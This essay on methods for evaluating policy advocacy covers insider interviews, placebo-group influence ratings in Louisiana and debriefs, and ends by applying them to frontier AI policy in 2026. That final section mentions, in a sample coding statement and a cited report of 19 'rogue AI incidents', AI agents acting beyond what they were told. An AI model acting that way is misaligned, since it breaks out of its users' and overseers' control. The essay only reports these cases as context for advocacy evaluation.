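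Later findings suggest that the error is not always conservative. The Niskanen Center podcast episode *Elites Misperceive the Public* presents research by Alexander Furnas on unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures. They all assumed public opinion was closer to their own than it really was. Adam Thal, the other guest, found that politicians overestimated how many financial difficulties their constituents faced, which a general conservative bias would not predict.

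Furnas's result matters most for bellwether interviews because evaluators recruit from the same groups. If people project their interests as well as their opinions onto others, a journalist who is worried about preschool will tend to think that people in the state capital are too. Coffman and Reed's opening question is about what is at the top of the state's agenda, so the answer may mix the respondent's own priorities with a guess about everyone else's. An evaluator can separate the two by also asking which issues have taken up most of the respondent's working time in the past month.

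Most of this research measures whether people support a policy, not how much they care about it. *Decision-makers' acquaintance with the public's priorities in health services* comes closer to measuring salience. It compared the views of senior, unelected decision makers in the Israeli health system with a separate survey of the public, and found that the decision makers judged the public's priorities with mixed accuracy. They thought people wanted "indulgences" such as second opinions and private hospitals, while the public strongly preferred nursing care and prevention.

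Contact with advocates may be one source of error. *Do interest groups bias MPs' perception of party voters' preferences?* sets out the argument that members of parliament meet organised and well-informed people more often than typical voters, and so misjudge what those voters want. A busy campaign could therefore convince the legislators it visits that the public cares about its issue, even if the public does not.

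These studies probably understate how well insiders do the task evaluators give them. A legislator sees her colleagues every week and soon finds out if she has misjudged them, but she rarely finds out when she has misjudged voters. An evaluator should therefore ask respondents about groups they deal with. For example, it is better to ask a committee clerk "What has the budget committee been talking about?" than "What do people in this state care about?"

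### How rarely debates are reframed

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) found that only 4 of 98 Washington issues had a new frame by the next Congress. An evaluator can use that figure as a base rate when judging a claim that a debate has changed. To avoid choosing famous cases, the researchers asked each lobbyist about the last issue they had dealt with. Some of the issues were major trade and health bills, while others interested hardly anyone outside a single profession.

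In one of the four, the Bush administration added local control to an argument over roads in national forests that had previously been about environmental damage, maintenance costs and access for logging. In another, shops began to argue that exempting internet sales from tax was unfair to them. Until then, the debate had been about new taxes and lost public revenue.

Treating the 98 issues as a simple random sample gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 10 percent around the 4 percent estimate. Leaving out 13 issues that had effectively ended raises the estimate to 4 in 85, or 4.7 percent. The method may have missed some cases. For each issue, the researchers re-interviewed one person, reminded them of their earlier main argument and asked whether they still used it. This made it easy to say yes, although the researchers also checked news stories and other documents.

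People in Washington apparently believe that reframing is much more common. Berry and colleagues suggest that insiders think so because they see so much spin every day and remember the great successes, such as the phrase "partial birth abortion." This is the researchers' impression, since they did not survey insiders on the question. But if it is right, some of the people an evaluator interviews will be too ready to say that a debate has changed.

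An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose interviews detect 80 percent of reframings but also falsely indicate one on 10 percent of issues whose framing is stable. If 40 of 1,000 issues have been reframed, the interviews detect 32 of them and produce 96 false reports on the other 960. Only 32 of the 128 reports, or 25 percent, are correct.

If the evaluator also examines speeches, with the same error rates, and accepts a reframing only when both sources show it, about 26 correct reports and 10 false ones remain, so the proportion correct rises to 73 percent. It would rise less if the two sources' errors were related, for example because the interviewees had formed their impressions from the same speeches.

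The right base rate for a particular campaign may also be higher than 4 percent. Foundations do not choose issues at random, and a disaster can make people see an old issue in a new way, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident did for nuclear power. An evaluator can start from a higher figure but should explain why before reading the interviews.

Some insiders who report that an issue has been reframed may be accurately describing a smaller change than the one claimed. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) distinguish the frame an individual advocate uses from the way a whole political community comes to define an issue, and call these the "two faces" of framing. A coalition may have changed its message completely, and everyone who meets its lobbyists will have noticed, but the rest of the legislature may still be debating the issue in the old terms. The evaluator therefore needs to ask who has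 started using the new frame.

### When interviews and records disagree

Before the second wave of interviews, the evaluator should settle the codebook, the comparison issues and how to handle disagreements between the interviews and the public record. To prepare for disagreements, the evaluator lists which records should change if attention has risen, and how soon. For a technical budget item, the list might include committee amendments and spending but not newspaper articles. Without such a list, an evaluator can nearly always find one record that supports the interviews.

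If insiders report growing attention to an issue but the public record shows no increase, the attention may be private or too recent to have left a trace, or the insiders may be mistaken. The best clue is who reported the increase. If bellwethers with no connection to the issue named it unprompted, and more often than before, private attention is a reasonable explanation. If the reports come mainly from advocates and the officials they recommended, the campaign may only have become more prominent among people who already knew it.

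As in a debrief, the evaluator should then ask for checkable details. "The budget committee's staff have started asking about preschool" points to particular offices and their documents, unlike "Everyone is talking about it." If nothing has appeared in the listed records by the date set in advance, the report should say that insiders perceived a rise but no record confirmed it.

A missing public record does not prove insiders wrong, especially on subjects that legislators have reason to keep quiet about. The nuclear evaluation found money for naval fuel research in the budget, but would have missed the research if it had relied on posts. Evaluators should therefore check several kinds of record before concluding that a rise did not happen.

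If the record shows a rise that insiders did not notice, the evaluator should first find out how many people produced it. Ten more members posting about an issue can raise the total considerably without affecting the other 500. The evaluator should then check whether the comparison issues also rose and whether the search terms picked up something unrelated. The evaluator should also exclude advocates' own articles and events from the count.

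The weight of the record also depends on how much time or money the activity took. A post takes a minute, while a hearing uses committee time and a budget line takes money from something else. If only posts have increased, the insiders may be right that nothing important has changed. If posts, hearings and spending have all increased, and many members are involved, the record deserves more weight than the interviews. The insiders may have missed the change because they had left office or because it was so gradual that they got used to it.

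Evaluators need one more check on framing, because people can change their words without changing their argument. When President George W. Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts ran into trouble, the White House began calling them "personal" accounts. A word count would have picked up the change, but the new term never caught on and the proposal was the same. If the public record contains new vocabulary but insiders say the debate has not changed, an evaluator should read a sample of the speeches and code the problem, cause and remedy in each.

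If insiders report a new frame but it does not appear in the speeches, the speeches are probably the better guide, because new frames are rare. The evaluator can still report that the advocates changed their own message if dated documents show it.

Insiders read the news, so evaluators also need to check cases where interviews and records agree. If a bellwether says an issue has risen on the agenda because she keeps seeing it in the paper, her answer doesn't independently confirm the count of news stories. The interviewer should ask each respondent how they know, and the evaluator should give more weight to those who mention a meeting, a request or a conversation of their own.

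## Whether insiders can tell who caused a change

Once interviews and public records both show that legislators have taken up an issue, the foundation that paid for the advocacy will want to know whether its grantees are the reason. This causal claim is the hardest of the three an evaluator may have to support, and the cheapest way to test it is to ask people who were close to the decision. Political scientists call influence measured this way "attributed influence". *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) lists this method as one of three broad approaches, alongside tracing the process and checking how much a group got of what it wanted.

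### Forty-two cards and a fictional group

*Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2013) examines House Bill 976, a school choice law that Louisiana adopted in 2012. Until then only New Orleans had a voucher scheme, which paid for children from poorer families to attend private schools. The law extended it to the whole state and made it easier to set up charter schools. It passed the House 60 to 43 and the Senate 24 to 15.

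The researchers chose six organisations that had lobbied on the bill. The state's main business association and three groups with large foundation grants had supported it, while the teachers' union and the school boards' association had opposed it. The researchers also invented a seventh organisation with a plausible name as a placebo, so any credit it received would show how much respondents give by default.

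Each respondent received 42 cards, each pairing one of seven organisations with one of six tactics: personal communication, political support, grassroots campaigns, media outreach, research material, and seminars and events. The respondent sorted the cards into seven categories, from least influential (1) to most influential (7). Each category could hold a limited number of cards, with few at the ends and most in the middle, so nobody could rate everything highly. Sorting took about 20 minutes, which put many people off. Late in the survey, the researchers sent non-respondents a short form on which they only had to rank the seven organisations.

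Of the 194 people invited, 72 (37 percent) responded. They included 83 percent of the 52 political insiders, such as lobbyists, association leaders and policy analysts, and 37 percent of the 35 legislators in key positions, but only 15 percent of the other 107 legislators. These figures overstate participation because they count people who formally declined, according to the technical appendix to the Brookings Institution's *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*. The ratings below come from 64 people.

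| Organisation | Position on the bill | 25 legislators | 39 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Association of Business and Industry | For | 5.42 | 5.24 |
| Black Alliance for Educational Options | For | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Louisiana Federation for Children | For | 3.64 | 4.97 |
| Louisiana Association of Public Charter Schools | For | 3.91 | 4.25 |
| Louisiana Federation of Teachers | Against | 3.27 | 2.93 |
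| Louisiana School Boards Association | Against | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Placebo group | None | 2.78 | 2.39 |

### Default credit and reputation

Legislators gave the teachers' union an average influence score of 3.27, about half a point above the 2.78 they gave the placebo group, an organisation that did not exist. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have read the union's score as modest influence. In the sample as a whole, both opposing groups scored 0.6 above the placebo group. That gap was statistically significant, so respondents could on average distinguish real groups on the losing side from an invented one, though only by a small margin.

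The card sort may have inflated the placebo group's score, since the lowest category probably had no room for all of the placebo group's six cards. But this cannot fully explain the score, because the group still averaged 2.37 on the short form, where anyone could have ranked it last with a 1. *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise in Tennessee and North Carolina with an ordinary scale whose lowest point was labelled "No influence." The placebo group averaged about 1.7 in one state and 2.5 in the other.

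Whitehurst and colleagues treat the placebo group's score as the zero point of an influence scale. That works for an unknown group, but the business association was well known. It had made more than $780,000 in political contributions in the 2011–12 election cycle, and it published scores rating legislators' votes. Even if it had ignored this bill completely, respondents might have rated it well above a group they had never heard of. An evaluator can check for this by adding a second placebo group, a real and prominent organisation that took no part in the debate over the bill.

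An organisation's reputation for influence can differ greatly from its results. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. They asked each one to rate its own influence and name others that were influential, then compared what organisations had requested on 44 items in two bills with what parliament decided. Organisations with bigger political budgets tended to rate themselves, and be seen by others, as more influential, but parliament's decisions matched their preferences less often. Their reputations could still be accurate, because big spenders may take on the hardest fights or prevent something worse. But an evaluator would reach different conclusions about money and influence depending on which measure they used.

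The Louisiana respondents also seem to have relied on general beliefs about lobbying. The three foundation-funded groups had specialised: one talked to Black legislators, one gave money to candidates and one supplied information about charter schools. Yet the groups ranked in nearly the same order for every type of tactic. The 27 people who sorted the cards even rated the placebo group's personal communication (3.1) above its grassroots campaign (2.4), although it had conducted neither. They presumably thought personal lobbying works better in general. This kind of survey is therefore a poor way to find out how a group exerted influence, and the short form, which gave similar overall ratings, is the better choice.

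### Who answers

Insiders rated the Black Alliance for Educational Options 1.2 points higher than legislators did, and the Louisiana Federation for Children 1.3 points higher. Some insiders belonged to the coalition that backed the bill and could have been promoting themselves, but both differences remained significant when the researchers excluded those insiders.

Insiders may have known more than legislators did. The Black Alliance concentrated on Black legislators, so other members may never have met its staff. The Federation for Children had changed its name, and one of its representatives suspected that legislators knew the person better than the organisation. Alternatively, insiders may overrate activity that reached few legislators because they hear a lot about each other's campaigns. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how influential either group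 was.

A funder would have learned different things depending on which group it asked. The Federation for Children scored 0.9 above the placebo group among legislators and 2.6 above it among insiders. Insiders made up 27 percent of the people invited but supplied 61 percent of the ratings, so a pooled average mostly reflects their views.

In the later study, Whitehurst and colleagues recommend surveying only insiders. They found no significant difference between legislators' and insiders' answers when they averaged all the groups on each side of a bill. Surveying only insiders would save money, but it looks like a mistake for a foundation that wants to know about one grantee, because averaging hid the two large gaps in Louisiana. The samples were also too small to show that legislators and insiders agree, with only 16 legislators in the Tennessee comparison. Evaluators should report legislators'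 and insiders' answers separately.

The same applies to supporters and opponents of the bill. Of the respondents whose position was clear, 45 had favoured it and 10 had opposed it. Supporters put the teachers' union 0.4 above the placebo group, and opponents put it 1.6 above. Giving the two sides equal weight would raise the union's margin to about 1.0, though ten opponents are a weak basis for an estimate.

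### Forcing choices, and asking soon

Making respondents distinguish between groups was a good idea, but the card sort forced each respondent's ratings on the 42 cards to average 4. One group could therefore gain credit only if another lost it, and a respondent who believed that none of the groups had mattered could not say so.

This was a real possibility in Louisiana. Many people credited the law to Governor Bobby Jindal, whose office largely controlled the bill's content and the strategy for passing it, but the cards did not include him. The Tennessee questionnaire added a question asking respondents to rate advocacy groups as a whole against the governor's office, the state board of education, civic leaders and the general public. An evaluator could add a similar question to a forced ranking of the groups.

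The Louisiana survey also came 13 months after the law passed. By then, legislators had dealt with the same groups for another year, and the state's supreme court had just ruled the voucher scheme's funding unconstitutional. One legislator asked the researchers whether they knew the bill had been "thrown out." Surveying legislators within a few weeks of the law's passage would avoid much of the influence of later events.

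"Influence" is a vague thing to rate from 1 to 7. Evaluators could instead ask insiders to estimate how likely the bill was to pass, given everything that happened, and how likely it would have been to pass if the group had stayed out. An insider who answers 90 and 88 percent thinks the group added 2 percentage points, however impressive its campaign was. These answers would still be guesses, but they would directly address the causal claim.

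### The case for trusting insiders

The argument that informed observers can identify causes has four premises:

1. Insiders see the events that connect a campaign to a decision.
2. They can judge what would have happened without the campaign.
3. They say what they believe.
4. Their individual errors largely cancel out when an evaluator combines their answers.

If all four hold, a campaign that most insiders credit probably did make a difference.

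Teles and Schmitt argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people in a policy network generally form reasonably accurate views of which peers do good work and which ones policymakers take seriously. They compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns from many unreliable sources by knowing how each one is unreliable. However, insiders can know whom legislators take seriously without knowing who changed a particular decision, and some decisions happen where no outsider can watch.

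People's honesty is more doubtful when they describe their own work. In North Carolina, leaders of advocacy groups often named their own group as the main force behind the content of a charter school bill, while legislators tended to name several. Sincere people can also be wrong about themselves. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler reanalysed interviews in which 776 American lobbyists said how many of their objectives they had achieved on particular proposals. When the outcome was the opposite of what they wanted, 32 percent still said they had achieved most or all of their objectives. Lobbyists with high incomes, experience in Congress or a home near Washington were especially likely to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate it.

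Combining answers helps with errors like these. A lobbyist's own rating correlated with the actual outcome at 0.37, but the average rating of everyone on the same side correlated at 0.63. Evaluators should therefore prefer several people's accounts to one. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, and a Delphi panel can likewise converge on a wrong answer. The lobbyists were also rating success, which is easier to judge than influence because a group can get everything it wanted without affecting the decision.

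The weakest premise is that insiders can tell what would have happened otherwise. They could not observe how the Louisiana legislature would have voted without the business association's lobbying, and they all knew who had won by the time of the survey, which could have biased their answers.

### When outcomes colour credit

In Louisiana, where the bill passed, its supporters scored 2.05 above the placebo group on average and its opponents 0.59. In Tennessee, where a voucher bill died in a House committee, the overall ratings of the two sides did not differ significantly, and opponents came out ahead on influence over legislators' support. Whitehurst and colleagues count this as evidence that the survey works, because winners should have had more influence than losers. (The Walton Family Foundation, which funds education advocacy, paid for the later study but had no part in the research.)

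The ratings would also match the outcomes if respondents knew nothing except the result. Someone who remembers only that the bill passed can infer that its supporters must have been effective, and so credit the advocates for what was due to a governor's determination or to luck. The match is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are valid.

In North Carolina, the charter school bill passed only after legislators had weakened it. They made a planned independent oversight board advisory, and they lowered the licensing requirements for charter school teachers instead of dropping them entirely. Both changes moved the bill in the direction that opponents of deregulation would have wanted, yet respondents rated the opponents' influence on its content no higher than the placebo group's. Supporters may have made the concessions for their own reasons, since one charter school group helped negotiate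 the changes. But the low rating could also mean that people give little credit to the side that lost the final vote.

An evaluator could measure the effect of knowing the outcome by surveying half the respondents just before the vote and the other half just after it. If ratings of the winners jumped over those few days, most of the jump would reflect the result rather than anything the winners had done.

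### Testing accounts against rival explanations

One defence of expert attribution is that evaluators can treat each insider's verdict as a hypothesis and look for evidence that would favour a different explanation. Patton's *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008) describes a version of this called the General Elimination Method. The evaluator lists everything that could have produced the decision, works out what traces each cause would have left, and rules out the causes whose traces are missing.

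Patton used this method to evaluate a campaign that spent more than $2 million over nine months trying to influence a US Supreme Court case. The evaluators interviewed 45 people, including the lawyers who argued each side, and examined hundreds of documents. They concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision. Patton distinguishes this from attribution, which would mean proving that the campaign caused the decision.

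The approach is much better than a rating scale, but its conclusion depends on which rival explanations the evaluator considers and whether evidence about them exists. The justices deliberate in private, and Patton accepts that what moved them remains speculation until they or their clerks talk. Outsiders cannot examine the evaluator's reasoning either, because everyone involved agreed to keep the full report confidential after the campaigners feared alerting their opponents. Saying that the campaign contributed significantly still implies that it made the decision more likely, which is a claim about what would have happened without the campaign.

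The Louisiana researchers also tested accounts by asking the three foundation-funded groups to set out how each tactic had led to the law, then looking for evidence of each step. The Black Alliance said its conversations had won over Black legislators. An insider confirmed that support among these legislators had grown considerably since 2008, and said another organisation had let the Alliance take the lead in approaching them.

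A rival explanation is that the governor's pressure moved Democrats in general. The published votes allow a rough check. Ten of the 31 members of the Black Caucus (32 percent) voted for the bill, compared with 20 of the 60 Democrats who voted (33 percent). The Alliance's target group was therefore no more likely than other Democrats to support the bill. This does not refute the claim, since Black legislators may have started out more hostile to vouchers. The evaluator's next step is to find out how both groups had voted on vouchers in 2008 and which members the Alliance met.

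As in a debrief, insiders are more useful for reporting who met whom and when than for judging whether a campaign was decisive.

### What a remembered message adds

Bellwethers sometimes repeat an advocate's argument or recall who made it to them. For a message to change a decision, it has to reach someone, be remembered, change what they think and change what they do, and their action has to affect the result. Recall is good evidence for the first two steps. If nobody in a legislature remembers a campaign's argument, it is less likely that the argument persuaded legislators, although the campaign could still have worked in other ways, such as by helping sympathetic candidates win seats.

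Insiders' memory of an advocacy effort is weak evidence that it influenced them. A Tennessee legislator clearly remembered an advocacy group bringing a supporter of vouchers to his office, but he thought the visitor did not understand the legislation and continued to oppose the bill.

The charter school association in Louisiana left better evidence. It had briefed legislators on the bill, and video of the House debate shows one of them correcting a colleague who had misunderstood how many ways there would be to authorise a charter school. Another member said the debate that day had influenced him to vote in favour, but he did not mention the exchange about charter schools. Even if that exchange had persuaded him, his vote did not decide the outcome, because the bill passed the House by 17 votes.

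Advocates also often choose to brief people who already agree with them. Suppose they brief ten legislators who already support a bill and ignore 20 who do not. If eight of the ten remember the message and only two of the 20 have picked it up, recall will correlate strongly with support even though the campaign changed nobody's mind. An interviewer who hears the campaign's argument should therefore ask when the respondent first heard it, what they thought before, and what they did differently afterwards. The evaluator can then check the dates against votes and cosponsorships, and see whether legislators the advocates never approached changed their positions at the same time.

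## Interviews, ratings and debriefs on frontier AI policy

Evaluators developed these methods on issues such as preschool and tobacco, which most legislators could ignore in most years. Advocacy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, is harder to evaluate. Legislators already talk about AI for many reasons, and an accident at one company can change what they say within days.

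### AI on the policy agenda in late 2026

Members of both chambers of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by a Republican and a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

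Few insiders expected much of this to pass. In April, 11 percent of the senior congressional staff who answered Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass that Congress. In the 2024 edition, 13 percent expected AI regulation that year. The questions were worded differently, but two years of new bills do not seem to have made staff more hopeful. Shutt (2026), in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, described a brief September session before members went back to campaigning. A Senate vote on data centres' effect on energy costs failed on 30 September, according to Nichols (2026) in *GOP's lost week*. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) lists the farm bill, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress among the year-end business, but not AI.

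The European Union already has an AI law, so the argument there is about when and how strictly to apply it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An evaluator in Brussels should therefore ask about delay and enforcement, not whether to adopt AI rules.

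The Labour MP Alex Sobel writes in PoliticsHome that Britain's new government has raised AI policy to Cabinet level. He has introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The advocacy organisation ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this type rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Ministers have been noncommittal. In February a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. The government replied that it keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

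### Why "name the top three issues" stops working

How high AI seems to rank depends heavily on the question. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's survey in which AI ranked far above every other subject. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), it ranked second to last. The British figures come from polls of the public by YouGov (2026) and Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2026).

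| Question | Who answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which three areas most need additional federal regulation? | 2,060 US policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers, February to April 2026 (Penta Group) | 51% |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters in the midterms? | Senior congressional staff, April 2026 (Punchbowl News) | 6%, including data centres |
| Which issues facing the UK are most important? (up to three from a list) | 2,121 British adults, January 2026 (YouGov) | 5%, including other technology |
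| What are the most important issues facing Britain? | 1,003 British adults, July 2026 (Ipsos) | Not among the 11 most common answers |

The first two surveys were done in the same spring and included some of the same kinds of people, but one result is more than eight times the other. Neither included the standard bellwether question, an open-ended question about what is at the top of the policy agenda. Nobody seems to have published bellwethers' answers to that question on AI, so an evaluator should try it on ten or fifteen people before designing a study around it.

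If most respondents name AI in the first wave, the share who name it has little room to rise. Suppose 51 of 60 respondents name AI in the first wave and 57 of a new 60 name it in the second. The share rises from 85 to 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to 21 points. Even if all 60 had named it, the rise would have been only 15 points. A campaign could also double the number of legislators who worry about its specific problem without changing the result, if those legislators already named AI.

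A count of AI mentions is a poor measure even when it has room to rise, because people name AI for reasons unrelated to the campaign being evaluated. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) found that 64 percent held that view. A legislator who hears from these voters may well name AI among her top three issues. If her reason is electricity bills, an organisation that campaigns about loss of control should not count her as a success.

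### Asking which AI problem matters most

Interviewers can solve this by asking a narrower question after the general one: "Which AI problems or opportunities do the people you work with talk about most? Name up to three." Because this question raises the subject of AI, the answers do not show AI's place on the wider agenda. But a mention of loss of control is still unprompted, since the interviewer has not named any particular problem.

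The codebook below covers six frames. The sample statements are invented.

| Frame | The respondent has to say that | Sample statement | Rule for close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | AI systems act against people's intentions, or people may be unable to stop them | "Their agents are breaking into things nobody told them to touch." | If the speaker blames only weak passwords or careless staff, code "other" |
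| Misuse | Somebody uses AI to do deliberate harm | "Some idiot with a laptop will be able to shut off a city's water." | The harmful intention has to be a person's |
| Jobs | AI affects employment, pay or working conditions | "I have four call centres in my district and I doubt one will be left by 2030." | "The economy" alone is not enough |
| Children's safety | AI products affect minors | "Parents come up to me about chatbots. Nobody comes up to me about superintelligence." | Fake nude images of a child also count as misuse |
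| Rivalry with China | AI affects the balance of power with China | "Every month we spend writing rules is a month we give Beijing." | Chinese hackers using AI count as misuse, unless the speaker also mentions the race |
| Energy and data centres | AI facilities affect bills, water, land or the power supply | "First thing they ask me about AI is why the electric bill went up." | Building more power stations to beat China gets both codes |

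Coders should code each statement separately, because one answer can contain several. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) used the statement as its unit of analysis for six Senate hearings with 21 witnesses. This approach helps with remarks like those of Representative Yassamin Ansari at a House roundtable. She raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min. Only energy consumption clearly fits one of the six frames.

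The coding scheme therefore needs an "other" code, with the respondent's words attached. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a bill on digital replicas of people's voices and faces that may not concern children or crime. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that two-thirds of the British MPs in a YouGov survey were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) worried most about concentration of power. If many respondents give the same "other" answer, it can become its own code.

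Coders also need to record separately whether the respondent sees a threat or an opportunity, and what remedy they want. In speeches on AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg found that 55 percent of the responses speakers proposed were to enable or invest in AI, and 22 percent were to regulate or restrict it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 American states and found that the committees emphasised benefits more than risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. A codebook that covered only dangers would miss much of what legislators say and make them sound more worried than they are. Evaluators can test draft codes on policymakers' own language in documents like these committee reports before the first interview.

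Training on difficult cases is worth the time. The language model that coded speeches for Chueri and Törnberg agreed with their lead coder at a kappa of 0.95 on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches that the researchers chose largely for their difficulty, its agreement with a second coder was 0.68.

To look for the advocates' messages, the evaluator needs phrases that only they use, and these are scarce in AI policy. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, then quoted the line "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Almost the same words appear in the statement that ControlAI asks politicians to sign. But Lord Fairfax attributed the line to scientists and company heads, so a respondent who repeats it could have got it from many places, possibly including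 a chatbot. Two offices may use the same phrase because they asked the same model. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that in Penta's survey, 27 percent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025.

Speeches that advocates helped to write also make the public record harder to interpret. The MP who opened the debate in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group. An evaluator who counts speeches should exclude these or report them separately as direct results of the campaign.

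### Finding respondents with no stake in AI

An evaluator can count people as unconnected if, in the three years before the first wave, they had no job, grant or other payment from an AI company, an AI safety group or a major funder of either, and took no public position on AI regulation. An office that hosts a fellow paid for by such a funder counts as connected. For politicians, the evaluator needs a threshold for campaign donations, because AI companies may donate to so many of them that excluding every recipient would leave an unrepresentative sample.

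The evaluator should not disqualify anyone the advocates briefed after the first wave, because finding out whether briefings changed what people say requires including people who were briefed.

The evaluator should use public records to check whether potential interviewees have connections to AI safety groups, since a screening question about those groups would reveal the sponsor's interest. People who work on AI policy should not choose the sample, because their community is small and the officials they know best are those who already talk to them.

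Standing surveys can avoid many of these problems. Punchbowl News regularly surveys congressional staff and lobbyists about current issues in Washington, and it ran five waves with congressional staff in 2025, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) had 187 respondents from lobbying, trade associations and similar work. If the organisers agreed to add an open question, the evaluator would get repeated answers from people recruited for reasons unrelated to AI. However, the samples are small, and the evaluator cannot use an online form to ask respondents what they meant. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, only 22 of them from the Senate. This method would suit the salience question better than the framing ones.

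For interviews, a general polling firm or a university politics department should send the invitations and ask about several issues. Until the open questions are over, the evaluator must hide which AI problem the sponsor cares about, because a respondent who knows that a safety group is paying will probably mention safety. The evaluator can disclose that AI is one of the issues, since in 2026 nobody would be surprised to hear it mentioned.

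Some of the best-informed people cannot speak freely. Officials may need permission to give interviews, and company employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. The interviewer can ask them what they hear from others instead of what they think or what their employer plans. Taking notes instead of recording, storing names separately from answers, and reporting no group of fewer than five also help. Even then, a phrase like "a former safety researcher now at the Commerce Department" could identify someone. The evaluator should not upload the notes to a service run by an AI company that respondents have discussed. People who left their posts within the past few months can talk more openly, but in this field their knowledge soon goes out of date.

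### Rating support for each proposal

A single rating for "support for AI regulation" would be almost useless. In the April Punchbowl News survey, 50 percent of Republican staff expected protections for children online to pass and 18 percent expected a federal AI framework to. Those are forecasts, but they suggest that the two subjects have very different politics. Advocates should rate each provision separately, using the scale from −2 for active opposition to 3 for a champion. Here are three invented legislators:

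| Legislator | Chatbot safeguards for children | Duty of care for frontier developers | Power to block a model | Overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and C both average 0 on the first three provisions, but A has firm views and leads on child safety, while C has taken no position on anything. Advocates who approached them in the same way would waste their time.

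The last column matters because the Senate draft combines three of these provisions. A might vote for the bill because it would override state laws, and B might vote against it for that same reason. Both would then be voting against their own views on the duty of care and the power to block models. An evaluator who used the final vote to test the advocates' ratings would conclude that the advocates had misjudged both legislators. Each rating also needs the date of the bill text it refers to, since negotiators can add or remove a provision without changing the bill's name.

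Penta Group scored 161 congressional candidates on a scale from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. But in a survey of congressional aides on a narrower question, reported in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57 percent of Democratic aides and 57.5 percent of Republican aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. A general scale is useful for predicting the next Congress's overall attitude toward AI, but it would not help a campaign identify which ten members it could win over next.

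Broad questions can also exaggerate agreement. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86 percent of aides thought the government, not private industry, should lead in regulating AI. An aide could give that answer and still oppose every AI bill proposed so far. The figure is an average of the two parties' results, 77 and 96 percent, so it is better to report the two separately.

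Few people lobby on frontier AI, and they share information constantly, so the usual raters' judgments are not very independent. Technology reporters and lobbyists for children's charities would be more independent, and the charity lobbyists would know better than AI safety groups who leads on child safety.

### Debriefs after bills and incidents

AI advocates have intense periods around bills and around incidents. An evaluator can plan for a bill's dates, such as a committee vote, but incidents are unscheduled and frequent. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. That is too many to hold a debrief after each one, so the campaign and the evaluator should agree beforehand what would trigger a debrief, for example a legislative hearing or a minister's statement about the incident.

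After an incident, the most informative question is who contacted whom first. If a legislator's office called the advocates the next morning, the incident created the demand and the advocates at most supplied a response. If the advocates had been meeting the office for months and it used a text they had already drafted, they have a stronger claim to influence. Call logs and dated drafts can confirm either version. The evaluator should also ask whether the advocates changed their message because of the incident, since coders need to know which wording predates it.

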